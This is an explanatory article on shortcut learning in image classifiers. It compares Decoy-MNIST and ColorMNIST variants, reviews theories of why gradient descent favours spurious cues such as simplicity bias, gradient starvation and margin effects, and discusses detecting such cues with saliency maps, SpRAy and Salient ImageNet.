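A network that used only the colour would score 0% on the test images of Heo and colleagues, because the colour is never the right one. The 15.1% must therefore come from images in which the network used the shape or misread the colour. Heo and colleagues compare it with the 10% that a random classifier would score, and describe it as only slightly better. In the corner version, a network that used only the square would be right on about a tenth of the images by luck. This difference between the tests explains little of the gap between 55% and 15.1%, because by the estimate above, the network of Ross and colleagues would still have scored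 about 50% if no test image had had the right shade.

The main reason is probably the size of the cue. The square covers 16 of 784 pixels, or 2% of the image, while the colour covers half the image. Any single pixel in that half reveals the label, so if a correction stops the network from using some of them, it can still get the label from the rest.

In the half-image version, position no longer identifies the cue either. Blackening the corners removes the square from every image, but no fixed region of the half-image version is safe to remove, because the part that holds the colour in one image may hold the digit in another. A network has to use the same pixel in some images and ignore it in others, so a correction needs a separate mask for each image. With these changes, the corrections that Heo and colleagues compared differed widely, with average accuracies from 14.5% to 96.9%.

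### Colour on the digit itself

In both versions of Decoy-MNIST, the cue is separate from the digit. Rieger and colleagues also made ColorMNIST, in which the digit itself is coloured. Each digit from 0 to 9 has its own colour in the training images, and these colours are inverted in the test images.

With ordinary training, the network's accuracy on the test images averaged 0.2% over thirty runs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. A score so far below chance means that the inverted colours consistently led the network to the wrong digit rather than just confusing it.

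A mask is of little use here because the cue, colour, occupies the same pixels as the digit, so covering one would also cover the other. However, a single pixel is enough to see the colour, while the shape appears only in groups of pixels. Rieger and colleagues built a correction on this difference, but it raised accuracy only to 31.0%.

Converting the images to greyscale would solve the task easily, but the colour was kept to measure how much a network relies on it. Most people would ignore the colour as irrelevant, which makes the network's failure easy to see.

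| | Corner square (Ross and colleagues) | Coloured half (Heo and colleagues) | ColorMNIST (Rieger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the cue | 16 of 784 pixels | Half of the image | All pixels of the digit |
| Overlap with the digit | None | None | Complete |
| Place of the cue | Moves between four corners | Moves between two halves | Same as the digit |
| Cue in the test images | Random shade | Colour of another digit | Inverted colours |
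| Test accuracy, ordinary training | 55% | 15.1% | 0.2% |

### Different data under the same name

Publications use the name "Decoy-MNIST" for the corner-square version, the coloured-half version and other variants. In *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), every image has a square in all four corners. A network scored 72.5% on that version, compared with 98.7% on digits without squares.

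Results also vary when the cue is a square in a single corner. Rieger and colleagues measured 60.1% for a small convolutional network after ordinary training. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) reports 63.9% for a network with one hidden layer. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reports 78.9%, compared with 98.8% without the squares.

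Wicker and Piratla also worked with Heo on the coloured version, so the same name refers to different data even in papers that share authors. A gradient penalty, which trains a network to be less sensitive to marked pixels, scores 72.5% in Heo and colleagues' paper and 92.2% in Ghitu and colleagues'. Much of this 20-point difference probably comes from the easier images in the second paper rather than from an improvement in the method.

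Coloured digits have the same problem. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) uses a "Colored-MNIST" with only two classes, the digits 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red, and swaps the colours in the test images. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy there, compared with 10% in ColorMNIST.

Comparisons are therefore safe only within one publication, between networks that had the same training and test images. Where researchers also tested on unmarked digits, the drop in score caused by the cue is more informative than the score. The drop was 41 points for Ross and colleagues, 26 points with squares in all four corners, and 20 points for Friedrich and colleagues.

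### From digits to photographs

Friedrich and colleagues repeated their test on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, which are harder to classify than digits. Adding squares reduced accuracy from 89.1% to 58.3%, a loss of 31 points, compared with 20 for the digits. This suggests that a cue does more damage when the core feature is harder to recognise. If so, results on digits may understate the damage a similar cue would do in medical images.

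Ghitu and colleagues tested a more realistic case by adding a small coloured patch to a corner of skin-lesion photographs. As in Decoy-MNIST, the colour matched the label in the training images but not in the test images. A network with ordinary training classified 50.3% of the test images correctly, no better than chance with two classes. A network with the best of their corrections reached 78.2%, which shows that the lesions themselves were informative.

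The patches in Decoy-MNIST are simpler than the ones in the ISIC archive. Their colour is related to the rest of the image only through the label, so ignoring them removes the whole problem, whereas ignoring the ISIC patches does not.

Friedrich and colleagues tested six corrections on both the digits and the 2019 ISIC skin photographs. All six raised accuracy on the digits with squares to between 96.6% and 99.1%, but none improved on the 88.4% that ordinary training achieved on the photographs. The second result is hard to interpret because there is no cue-free version of the photographs to show what accuracy was possible. The researchers examined saliency maps of a corrected network and found that the dark corners of some photographs might be a further cue, whereas the only false cue in the digits is the added square.

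*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a similar compromise for text. With fully synthetic data, researchers can be certain which features a model uses, but their findings may not hold for real data. The paper therefore adds artificial cues to real text and checks that the model has learned them. A model trained on this mixture should score close to 100% on synthetic text in which only the cue indicates the label, while one trained on the original text should do no better than chance. Decoy-MNIST also combines real handwriting with an artificial cue, and researchers could check a network the same way by showing it images that contain the squares but no digits.

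Digit experiments can also make a correction look easier to use than it is. Heo and colleagues chose each correction's settings using validation images whose colour belonged to the wrong digit. A developer whose photographs all contain the same correlation has no such images. Ross and colleagues warn that when validation images share the cue with the training images, accuracy on them may be a poor guide, because a setting that leaves the network dependent on the cue can score best.

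## Why training by gradient descent settles on the easier cue

In Decoy-MNIST and the ISIC photographs, no training image contradicts the cue, so relying on it causes no training errors for gradient descent to correct. Waterbirds needs a further explanation, because a network could lower its loss on the 240 exceptions by learning to recognise the birds.

### A model with two weights

Networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the average loss, adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Most developers use a small random batch of images for each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

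A model with two weights is enough to see how this can favour a cue. Let the label y be 1 or −1. The core feature always equals y. The cue has size 3, so it is 3y when it is right and −3y when it is wrong. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum. The sum times y is the margin m, which is positive for a correct answer and grows with the model's confidence. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), the two-class form of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Each image then pushes each weight by

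1/(1 + e^m) × y × (value of the feature),

and one step adds the average push, multiplied by the step size, to the weight. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. It is 0.5 at the start, when both weights are zero, and approaches zero as the model becomes confident in the right answer. An image that the model already classifies correctly and confidently has almost no further influence on the weights.

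With a step size of 1, the first two steps look like this:

| | Cue always right | Cue right in 95% of images |
|---|---|---|
| First push on the core weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First push on the cue weight | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Margin after one step, cue right | 5 | 4.55 |
| Margin after one step, cue wrong | No such training image | −3.55 |
| Second push on the core weight | 0.007 | 0.059 |
| Second push on the cue weight | 0.020 | −0.12 |

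When the cue is always right, the first step gives it three times the weight of the core feature because the cue is three times as large. The margin is then 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 3 = 5, of which the cue provides 4.5, and the push on the core weight drops from 0.5 to 0.007. Without the cue, the margin would be only 0.5 and the push would still be 0.38. More training does not change the ratio of the two weights, because every image pushes them in the same ratio of 1 to 3, so the model will always misclassify an image in which the cue is wrong.

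When the cue is right in 95% of the images, the model confidently misclassifies the other 5% after one step, so those images have nearly their full influence on the second step. They supply 83% of the second update to the core weight. They also outweigh all the other images in the update to the cue weight, which begins to fall. After 23 steps the core weight is about 1.9 and the cue weight about 0.6, and the model classifies every image correctly.

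The model recovers because it has no other way to fit the rare images. A network with millions of weights can memorise them instead. Suppose each image also contains 300 random values of typical size 1, representing details such as the exact arrangement of leaves behind a bird, and the cue is wrong in only one of 1,000 training images. The random values of any two images have little in common, so some set of weights can give a large output for the one exception and only small outputs for the rest.

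Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, and memorising can also take smaller weights than using the core feature. The core feature alone needs a weight of 1 to give every image a margin of at least 1. Using the cue and memorising the exception can give the same margins with weights whose squares add up to about a quarter. The memorised pattern does not help with new images, so the model misclassifies most new images in which the cue is wrong.

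### Simplicity bias

In the two-weight model, the cue has an advantage because it is larger. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, examined cues that have an advantage because they are simpler. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. The simplest kind of feature separates the classes at a single threshold, while a feature in which the classes alternate in several bands is more complex.

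"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" proves that a network with one hidden layer can come to rely on the simpler of two features even when both determine the label perfectly. The training data has one simple feature, one three-band feature and many coordinates of noise. After a fixed number of steps, the weights on the simple feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the banded feature, where d is the number of input coordinates, and the banded feature's weights have barely moved from their random starting values. The proof assumes that only the first layer learns, and it uses the hinge loss, which becomes exactly zero once the margin is large enough.

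Shah and colleagues made images that each joined a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four common image networks classified these MNIST-CIFAR images with 100% accuracy. Randomly swapping the photographs between test images left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, while swapping the digits made the outputs useless. The networks had ignored the photographs, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to learn from.

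The digit is always right in these images, which leaves training nothing to correct, but this explains the result at most partly. In a second experiment, on synthetic data, small networks used only a simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy, even though each of the complex features allowed 100%. They scored about 95% on test data from the same source. When trained without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. The bias can therefore lower accuracy even when the data does not change between training and testing.

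This evidence depends on features that researchers built themselves. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier work used partly artificial images because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature. It is hard to say, for example, how many straight pieces the shape of a duck requires. But networks again relied mainly on the digits in a later, ten-class version of the MNIST-CIFAR experiment, reported in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024).

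### Gradient starvation

Simplicity may explain why a network learns a cue first, but not why it fails to learn the core feature afterwards. One possible reason is that learning frequent features leaves too little gradient for learning rarer ones. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. The fall from 0.5 to 0.007 in the two-weight model is an example.

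*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turned the idea into a theorem. It describes each feature by its strength s and by the trained network's response to it, z. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the final response to feature 2:

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

The theorem proves this for two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the training examples. It assumes cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its weights hardly move during training. Such a network behaves like a linear model, which makes the mathematics manageable but leaves out much of what ordinary networks do.

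The same work illustrates the effect with a small experiment, in which a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. After a slight shift opened a narrow straight gap between them, the network used only the points' horizontal position. Longer training and several standard precautions against overfitting did not change this.

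The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This keeps the model from becoming so confident about its training images that they stop influencing what it learns. One test used coloured digits in two classes, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale digits. On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

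These gains depended on information that a developer may not have. For the coloured digits, the researchers chose the settings with access to the test conditions, and for CelebA they tuned four settings separately. The corrected network also still used colour. When shown colour without a digit, it predicted the label associated with that colour as often as the ordinary network did, but with less confidence, so the shape could override the colour when a digit was present.

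In the two-weight model, if the cue is always right, a penalty on the output also changes the two weights in the ratio of 1 to 3, so the cue keeps its advantage. Penalising confidence can help only if some training images contradict the cue, or if some other difference between the cue and the core feature affects the loss.

### Two kinds of skew

In the coloured digits, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so even an ideal classifier would use it. Waterbirds is different because the bird always determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur therefore studied tasks in which the core feature is always right, a linear rule can use it, and the cue is sometimes wrong. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (2020), they found that training can still go wrong in two ways.

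Their simplest example has the same four kinds of image as the two-weight model with a 95% cue. For data that a linear model can classify perfectly, gradient descent with cross-entropy gradually approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights of all classifiers that give every image a margin of at least 1. In this example, the max-margin classifier ignores the cue completely, so enough training should remove the model's reliance on it.

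But the approach is extremely slow. The cue's influence relative to the core feature shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger. In the two-weight model, the cue's contribution to the margin settles at about 1.5, while the core feature's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The core feature would need more than five million steps to contribute ten times as much as the cue. The first steps absorb the correlation and the later ones are too weak to remove it quickly, an effect Nagarajan and colleagues call a statistical skew.

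Researchers isolated the effect by duplicating images. A control set contained each image twice, once with the cue that matched its label and once with the opposite cue. In a second set, they repeated the matching images until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. The repetition added no new images and did not change the max-margin classifier. But networks trained on the second set relied more on the cue than those trained on the control set, for both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

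The other problem, a geometric skew, would remain even after infinite training. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more images, even if it uses only core features. They suspect this is because larger collections contain more unusual and difficult images, but they did not prove it. Fitting all the images with core features therefore takes large weights. A classifier can fit them with smaller weights if it uses the cue for the many images where the cue works and needs the core features only for the few exceptions.

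Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions, divided by the size needed to fit all images, in both cases with core features only. For a cue of size 1, the cue weight of the max-margin classifier must lie between

1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, the cue weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the cue lowers an image's margin by at least 1.2. This is enough to misclassify any image that had a margin of 1. If the exceptions are nearly as hard to fit as the whole collection, so that r is 0.9, the cue weight is at most 0.11. The final classifier therefore depends on the number and variety of counterexample images, and repeating the same few images does not change it.

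### Larger models and rare images

Under the geometric argument, the classifier can still use core features for the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, examined what happens when the classifier can memorise the exceptions instead. They varied model size while giving extra weight to images from small groups.

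On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. As the network grew, its training error disappeared, but its worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, models of different sizes used features from a fixed network. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, for a model too small to fit every training image, whereas models that fitted them all had at least 42.4%. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets. The large models had the highest test error rates in the smallest groups, even though they made no errors on the training images from those groups.

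Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the solution that memorises the fewest images. A model that relies on the cue must memorise the exceptions, while one that relies on the core feature must memorise every image where that feature is too noisy to give the answer. For a linear model with added noise coordinates, they proved that the squared weights grow with the number of exceptions if the model relies on the cue, and with the total number of images if it relies on the core feature. If exceptions are rare and the cue is much cleaner than the core feature, the large model uses the cue and does worse than guessing on its worst group.

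Simulations supported both conditions. Larger models no longer did worse on the worst group when the cue was right only half the time or was noisier than the core feature. But the proof covers an extreme case in which at most about one training image in 2,000 is an exception, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds.

Small networks also do poorly on the rare groups under ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every size, and greater size did harm only when training gave the rare groups extra weight. A small model has to make some errors on the training images, and these can fall on the rare images unless those images count for more. A large model can avoid these errors by memorising the rare images, whatever their weight.

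### The preference for large margins

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that a model can learn a shortcut even when the core feature is simple and the model isn't oversized. They used a linear model with a core feature of size 1 that was always right and a cue of size 10 that was right 90% of the time. They added 298 coordinates of random noise and trained on 1,000 examples, so the model had fewer weights than examples.

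After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model classified all of it correctly, with a loss of around a billionth, but was right on fewer than 40% of examples in a test set where the cue was mostly reversed. Its test accuracy was about 90% where the cue was right and about 30% where it was wrong. The model had used the cue to fit most of the training examples and the noise to fit the exceptions.

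Puli and colleagues blame the max-margin solution itself. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the margins and selects the classifier that achieves them with the smallest weights. A large cue needs only a small weight. Small weights on the noise are also enough to fit the exceptions when the noise has many coordinates, because a suitable set of weights on d coordinates raises an exception's margin in proportion to d but disturbs the other margins only in proportion to √d. The researchers proved that the final classifier depends more on the cue than on the core feature if the exceptions are few, the noise has enough coordinates and the cue is large enough.

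They propose aiming for equal margins instead of large ones. A model that uses the cue has larger margins on images where the cue is right, so a model with equal margins cannot be using it. In their linear task, with fewer weights than examples, a classifier with exactly equal margins must ignore both the cue and the noise. They tested four loss functions that discourage margins above a certain level, including spectral decoupling.

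| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, settings chosen with group labels | 70.8% | 72.8% |
| Margin losses, settings chosen with group labels | 75.9–80.5% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Ordinary training, settings chosen without group labels | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| Margin losses, settings chosen without group labels | 74.5–78.7% | 70.3–76.7% |

Every margin loss improved on ordinary training, though the figures average only two runs. On CelebA, changing only the step size and the penalty on large weights moved the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep the margins from growing, which has a similar effect to their losses. This may be why their ordinarily trained network did so much better on CelebA than the one in *Gradient Starvation*.

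### Where the accounts disagree

In all these accounts, the model learns the cue early and then lowers its loss without giving the cue up, but the accounts differ on what makes this possible. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the beginning of training and cannot explain why a model prefers one linear feature to another. They also show that their linear task violates an assumption behind the starvation theorem, yet spectral decoupling still works on that task. The success of spectral decoupling is therefore weak evidence for the theory it came from.

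Shah and colleagues found that networks learn boundaries very close to the training data, which seems to contradict the later accounts that blame a preference for large margins. *Gradient Starvation* suggests that both can be true, because the large margin is in the network's internal features and can coexist with a small margin in the original pixels. A tiny change to an image can then cause a large change in the features.

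The disagreement about model size comes largely from different assumptions. Sagawa and colleagues gave their model a noisy core feature, so the cue added real information. Puli and colleagues made the core feature perfectly predictive but the cue ten times as large. Each showed that certain conditions are sufficient for the failure, but not that they are necessary. Nagarajan and colleagues concluded that models can fail through more than one mechanism even on the simplest tasks, which fits the evidence better than any single account.

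How relevant each explanation is depends on the dataset. Neither memorisation nor a skew is needed to explain Decoy-MNIST, because its cue is always right. In Waterbirds, memorisation is central because the network has to fit 240 exceptions to the cue. The ISIC patches are in between, because the images without a patch still push the network to learn about lesions.

Gradient starvation also does not establish how much of the core feature a network fails to learn. Experiments that retrain only the last layer suggest that networks often learn the core feature but give it too little weight.

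### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the earlier proofs concern linear models, or networks that behave like them. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed a two-layer nonlinear network throughout training. In their data, the label depends on whether two values are the same or different, so neither value alone predicts it. A third value, the spurious cue, agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

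Both features grow exponentially at first, but the cue starts far ahead. Once it dominates, most examples have large margins, and the gradient that strengthens the core feature becomes exponentially small. So the core feature at first only grows more slowly and is suppressed later, as the starvation account would suggest. If λ is close enough to zero, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong. This happens even when there are about as many training examples as the network would need to learn the core feature without the cue.

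With a larger λ, simulations turned out better. The cue weights rose and then fell, and some hidden units learned the core feature. The network did not forget the cue, however, and different units went on detecting it. A simplified calculation for a single unit indicates how much the exceptions matter. The core feature grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ),

which is about 20 times as fast when 5% of examples contradict the cue as when 0.1% do. LaBonte and Muthukumar used new examples at every step, so their network had no opportunity to memorise exceptions. A network that sees the same 240 Waterbirds images again and again does, and may never reach this recovery.

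*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that a network learns the cue faster at the start when the cue's strength, multiplied by its correlation with the label, exceeds the core feature's strength. The proof again treats the network as nearly linear. In the two-weight model with a 95% cue, the product is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, compared with 1 for the core feature. The cue would lose its early advantage only if it were right in fewer than two thirds of the images.

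The margin account now has a direct challenge. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed a linear network trained on clusters of images, in which most images belong to clusters that share the cue. With squared-error loss and clusters in perpendicular directions, the weight on a cluster's direction is

w = πμ / (σ² + πμ²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, μ its distance from the origin and σ² the average spread within clusters. If there is no spread, the shares make no difference. With μ = 1 and σ² = 0.5, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.66 and one with 5% gets 0.09.

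Squared error does not keep falling as margins grow, so the preference for large margins cannot be the only cause. Lim and colleagues also proved that a linear network trained with cross-entropy and a very strong output penalty reaches the same balance of features as one trained with squared error. Spectral decoupling would then solve only part of the problem. This does not refute the theorem of Puli and colleagues, which assumes that the core feature has no spread. Photographs of birds vary a lot, which may be one reason the margin losses reached no more than about 80% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds.

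Lim and colleagues then measured how readily a pretrained ResNet-18 could learn different labelings of the same photographs. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on the spurious cue aligned better than the true labels with the directions in which the network learns fastest. Some agreement was expected, because the researchers had chosen the cue-based labels by looking at the network's predictions. A cleaner test used digits with a square patch in one corner. The patch's label became easier to learn as the patch grew from one pixel to 7 by 7. This supports the idea that the coloured half of an image is a stronger cue than a small grey square because it is larger.

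According to the theory in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while the randomness of small batches favours core features. This cannot hold in general, because the networks of LaBonte and Muthukumar and of Shah and colleagues were trained on batches and still learned the cue. Randomness may help in some settings, but most of the image networks that depend on spurious cues were trained with it too.

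*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that reducing a model's reliance on a cue can increase its loss on test data from the same source. This gives a theoretical reason for Ross and colleagues' warning about choosing settings on images that share the cue. Unlike accounts that assume a perfect core feature, the paper treats the cue as useful information, as surgical ink is in skin photographs.

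*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that its authors know of no general solution to simplicity bias. Their method trains a network, finds the strongest directions in its weights, and trains again with those directions blocked, so the network has to learn other features. Repeating this uncovered further features in an extreme test case. The method doesn't identify which features the label is meant to depend on, so someone still has to find out what each one responds to.

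## How a spurious cue is discovered

Most corrections start from a description of the cue, such as a mask over the coloured patch or a record of which images contain one. Sometimes a person who knows how the photographs were taken can provide this description. Otherwise, developers have to find the cue themselves, and they often begin with saliency maps, which estimate how much a network relied on each part of an image.

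### What a saliency map computes

The simplest maps use input gradients. For an image x and the network's score f_c for class c, the value at pixel i is

∂f_c(x) / ∂x_i,

the change in the score for a tiny change in that pixel. As Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, explain, these values are the weights of a linear function that approximates the network close to the image. The maps tend to be noisy. A gradient can also be near zero at a pixel that matters, if the score has stopped responding to small changes there.

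Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer contains many small grids, each recording where in the image the network detected a certain pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid A_k to get a weight a_k, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero:

map = max(0, Σ_k a_k A_k)

The result is smoother than a gradient map but coarse, because the grids have far fewer cells than the image has pixels.

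LIME does not need access to the network's internals. It divides the image into segments of similar colour, hides random selections of them, and records the class probability each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the probability from which segments are visible, and uses each segment's weight as its importance.

A developer looks through such maps for bright areas that lie outside the object and recur in many images of the same class. Schramowski and colleagues found the agar under the sugar-beet leaves this way. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known LIME example, a network that identified wolves by the snow behind them. A bright area only suggests a spurious cue, and editing the image tests for one more directly.

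### Sorting maps by strategy

Examining maps one by one is slow, and a cue that appears in a minority of images is easy to miss. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes such a cue in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a small text credit in one corner.

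In one comparison, a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model, both had excellent test accuracy. On some horse pictures, the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's maps highlighted a tag in the image. Cutting off the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" prediction but barely changed the network's. Pasting a tag into a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse".

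The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score. It starts at the output and passes each neuron's share R_j back to the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Lapuschkin and colleagues then developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort these maps. SpRAy computes a map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. Spectral clustering calculates eigenvalues from the similarities between maps, and a large gap between consecutive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups. A person can then examine a few groups instead of every map.

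The maps for horses fell into four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and other surroundings of riding, and two on the tag, one for portrait pictures and one for landscape. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares maps position by position. If so, the square in Decoy-MNIST would tend to produce a group for each corner, and a patch that can lie anywhere around a mole might not form a clear group.

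The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting maps by hand, so finding it again was an easy test for SpRAy. A more convincing result was that SpRAy exposed a cue they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes. The neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding, the strips added to make a photograph square before it enters the network. In aeroplane pictures these strips were mostly plain blue, and changing them strongly affected the network's output.

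### Can a map reveal a cue nobody suspects?

Adebayo and colleagues tested this by planting cues in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. The cue was a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it appeared only in images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, a hospital's tag appeared on the images of children who had not reached puberty.

To check that a network had learned a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its prediction switched to the cue's class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue. They then compared saliency maps using SSIM, an index of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above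 0.75 as high.

The table gives their results for the tag with two of the four kinds of map they tested. Guided backpropagation is a variant of input gradients that discards negative signals at each layer. The four did not include Grad-CAM or LIME.

| Comparison | Hands, input gradient | Hands, guided backpropagation | Dogs, input gradient | Dogs, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image with tag, spurious network: its map and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
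| Image with tag, normal network: its map and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Image without tag: maps of the spurious and the normal network | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag in images that have one. But they also highlight it when the network ignores it. With input gradients on the dog photographs, the normal network's maps resembled the ideal tag map more closely than the spurious network's did. A developer who saw such a map would wrongly conclude that the normal network relies on the tag.

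The last row represents a developer who examines only images without the cue. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps look much alike. The input-gradient maps differ more, but this helps little in practice, because the developer has no normal network for comparison and the map cannot highlight a tag that is absent from the image. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

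Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if the user thought to test for them, but it did not detect the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms.

Finally, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew that there might be spurious cues. Among those who did not, the median rating of a network that relied on a spurious cue was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested: a saliency method, TCAV or influence functions. The explanations made these participants more cautious, but not enough to reject the network.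 Among those who knew, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2, while the saliency group's median was 3.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more hopeful view. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on unknown cues, and its subtitle includes the claim that some explanations "may be effective". Adebayo and colleagues tested only some of the available methods, so their results don't rule this out. But those results are good evidence that an unremarkable set of maps doesn't prove a network is sound.

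### Cues that a heat map cannot show

The blur was hard to detect because a heat map shows which parts of an image a network used, and some cues have no distinct location. A colour cast covers the whole picture, as do the traces of camera and compression settings that Stojnić and colleagues studied. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists image quality among the cues that medical models have used.

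A cue on the object itself is even more misleading, because the map highlights the object as expected. In ColorMNIST, a network that uses only a digit's colour would still produce a map that highlights the digit. Similarly, a network that uses the smaller scale of the moles in the patched ISIC photographs would produce a map that highlights the mole. Even for the agar, the maps showed only the cue's location, not how the agar under infected leaves differed.

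One way to search for such cues is to remove the object and test how well a classifier still performs. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes a study that cropped every image in several collections to a small, apparently blank piece of background. The study found much more bias in collections photographed under controlled conditions, such as COIL-20, than in collections of pictures from the web, such as ImageNet. Like Noyan's eight-pixel experiment, this method can show that a cue to the class exists, but it does not identify the cue.

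### Searching all of ImageNet

ImageNet has a thousand classes, too many for anyone to guess the likely cues for each one. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, therefore started from individual neurons. They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because neurons in such networks often respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each class, they selected the five neurons in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score on average.

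Paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the five images that activated a neuron most strongly, along with heat maps and versions altered to increase the activation. They judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each neuron, and the majority decided. They found 160 of 1,160 class-neuron pairs to be spurious, affecting 93 of the 232 classes examined. One spurious cue was fingers for the class "band aid". Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the approach may miss cues that heat maps cannot show.

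*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the search to the other 768 classes, which brought the total to 630 spurious pairs in 357 classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that 137 workers contributed to the extension, each completing about 140 tasks at 10 cents per task. Together they made roughly 19,200 judgements for about $1,920, which is about 240 hours of work at the reported average of $8 an hour.

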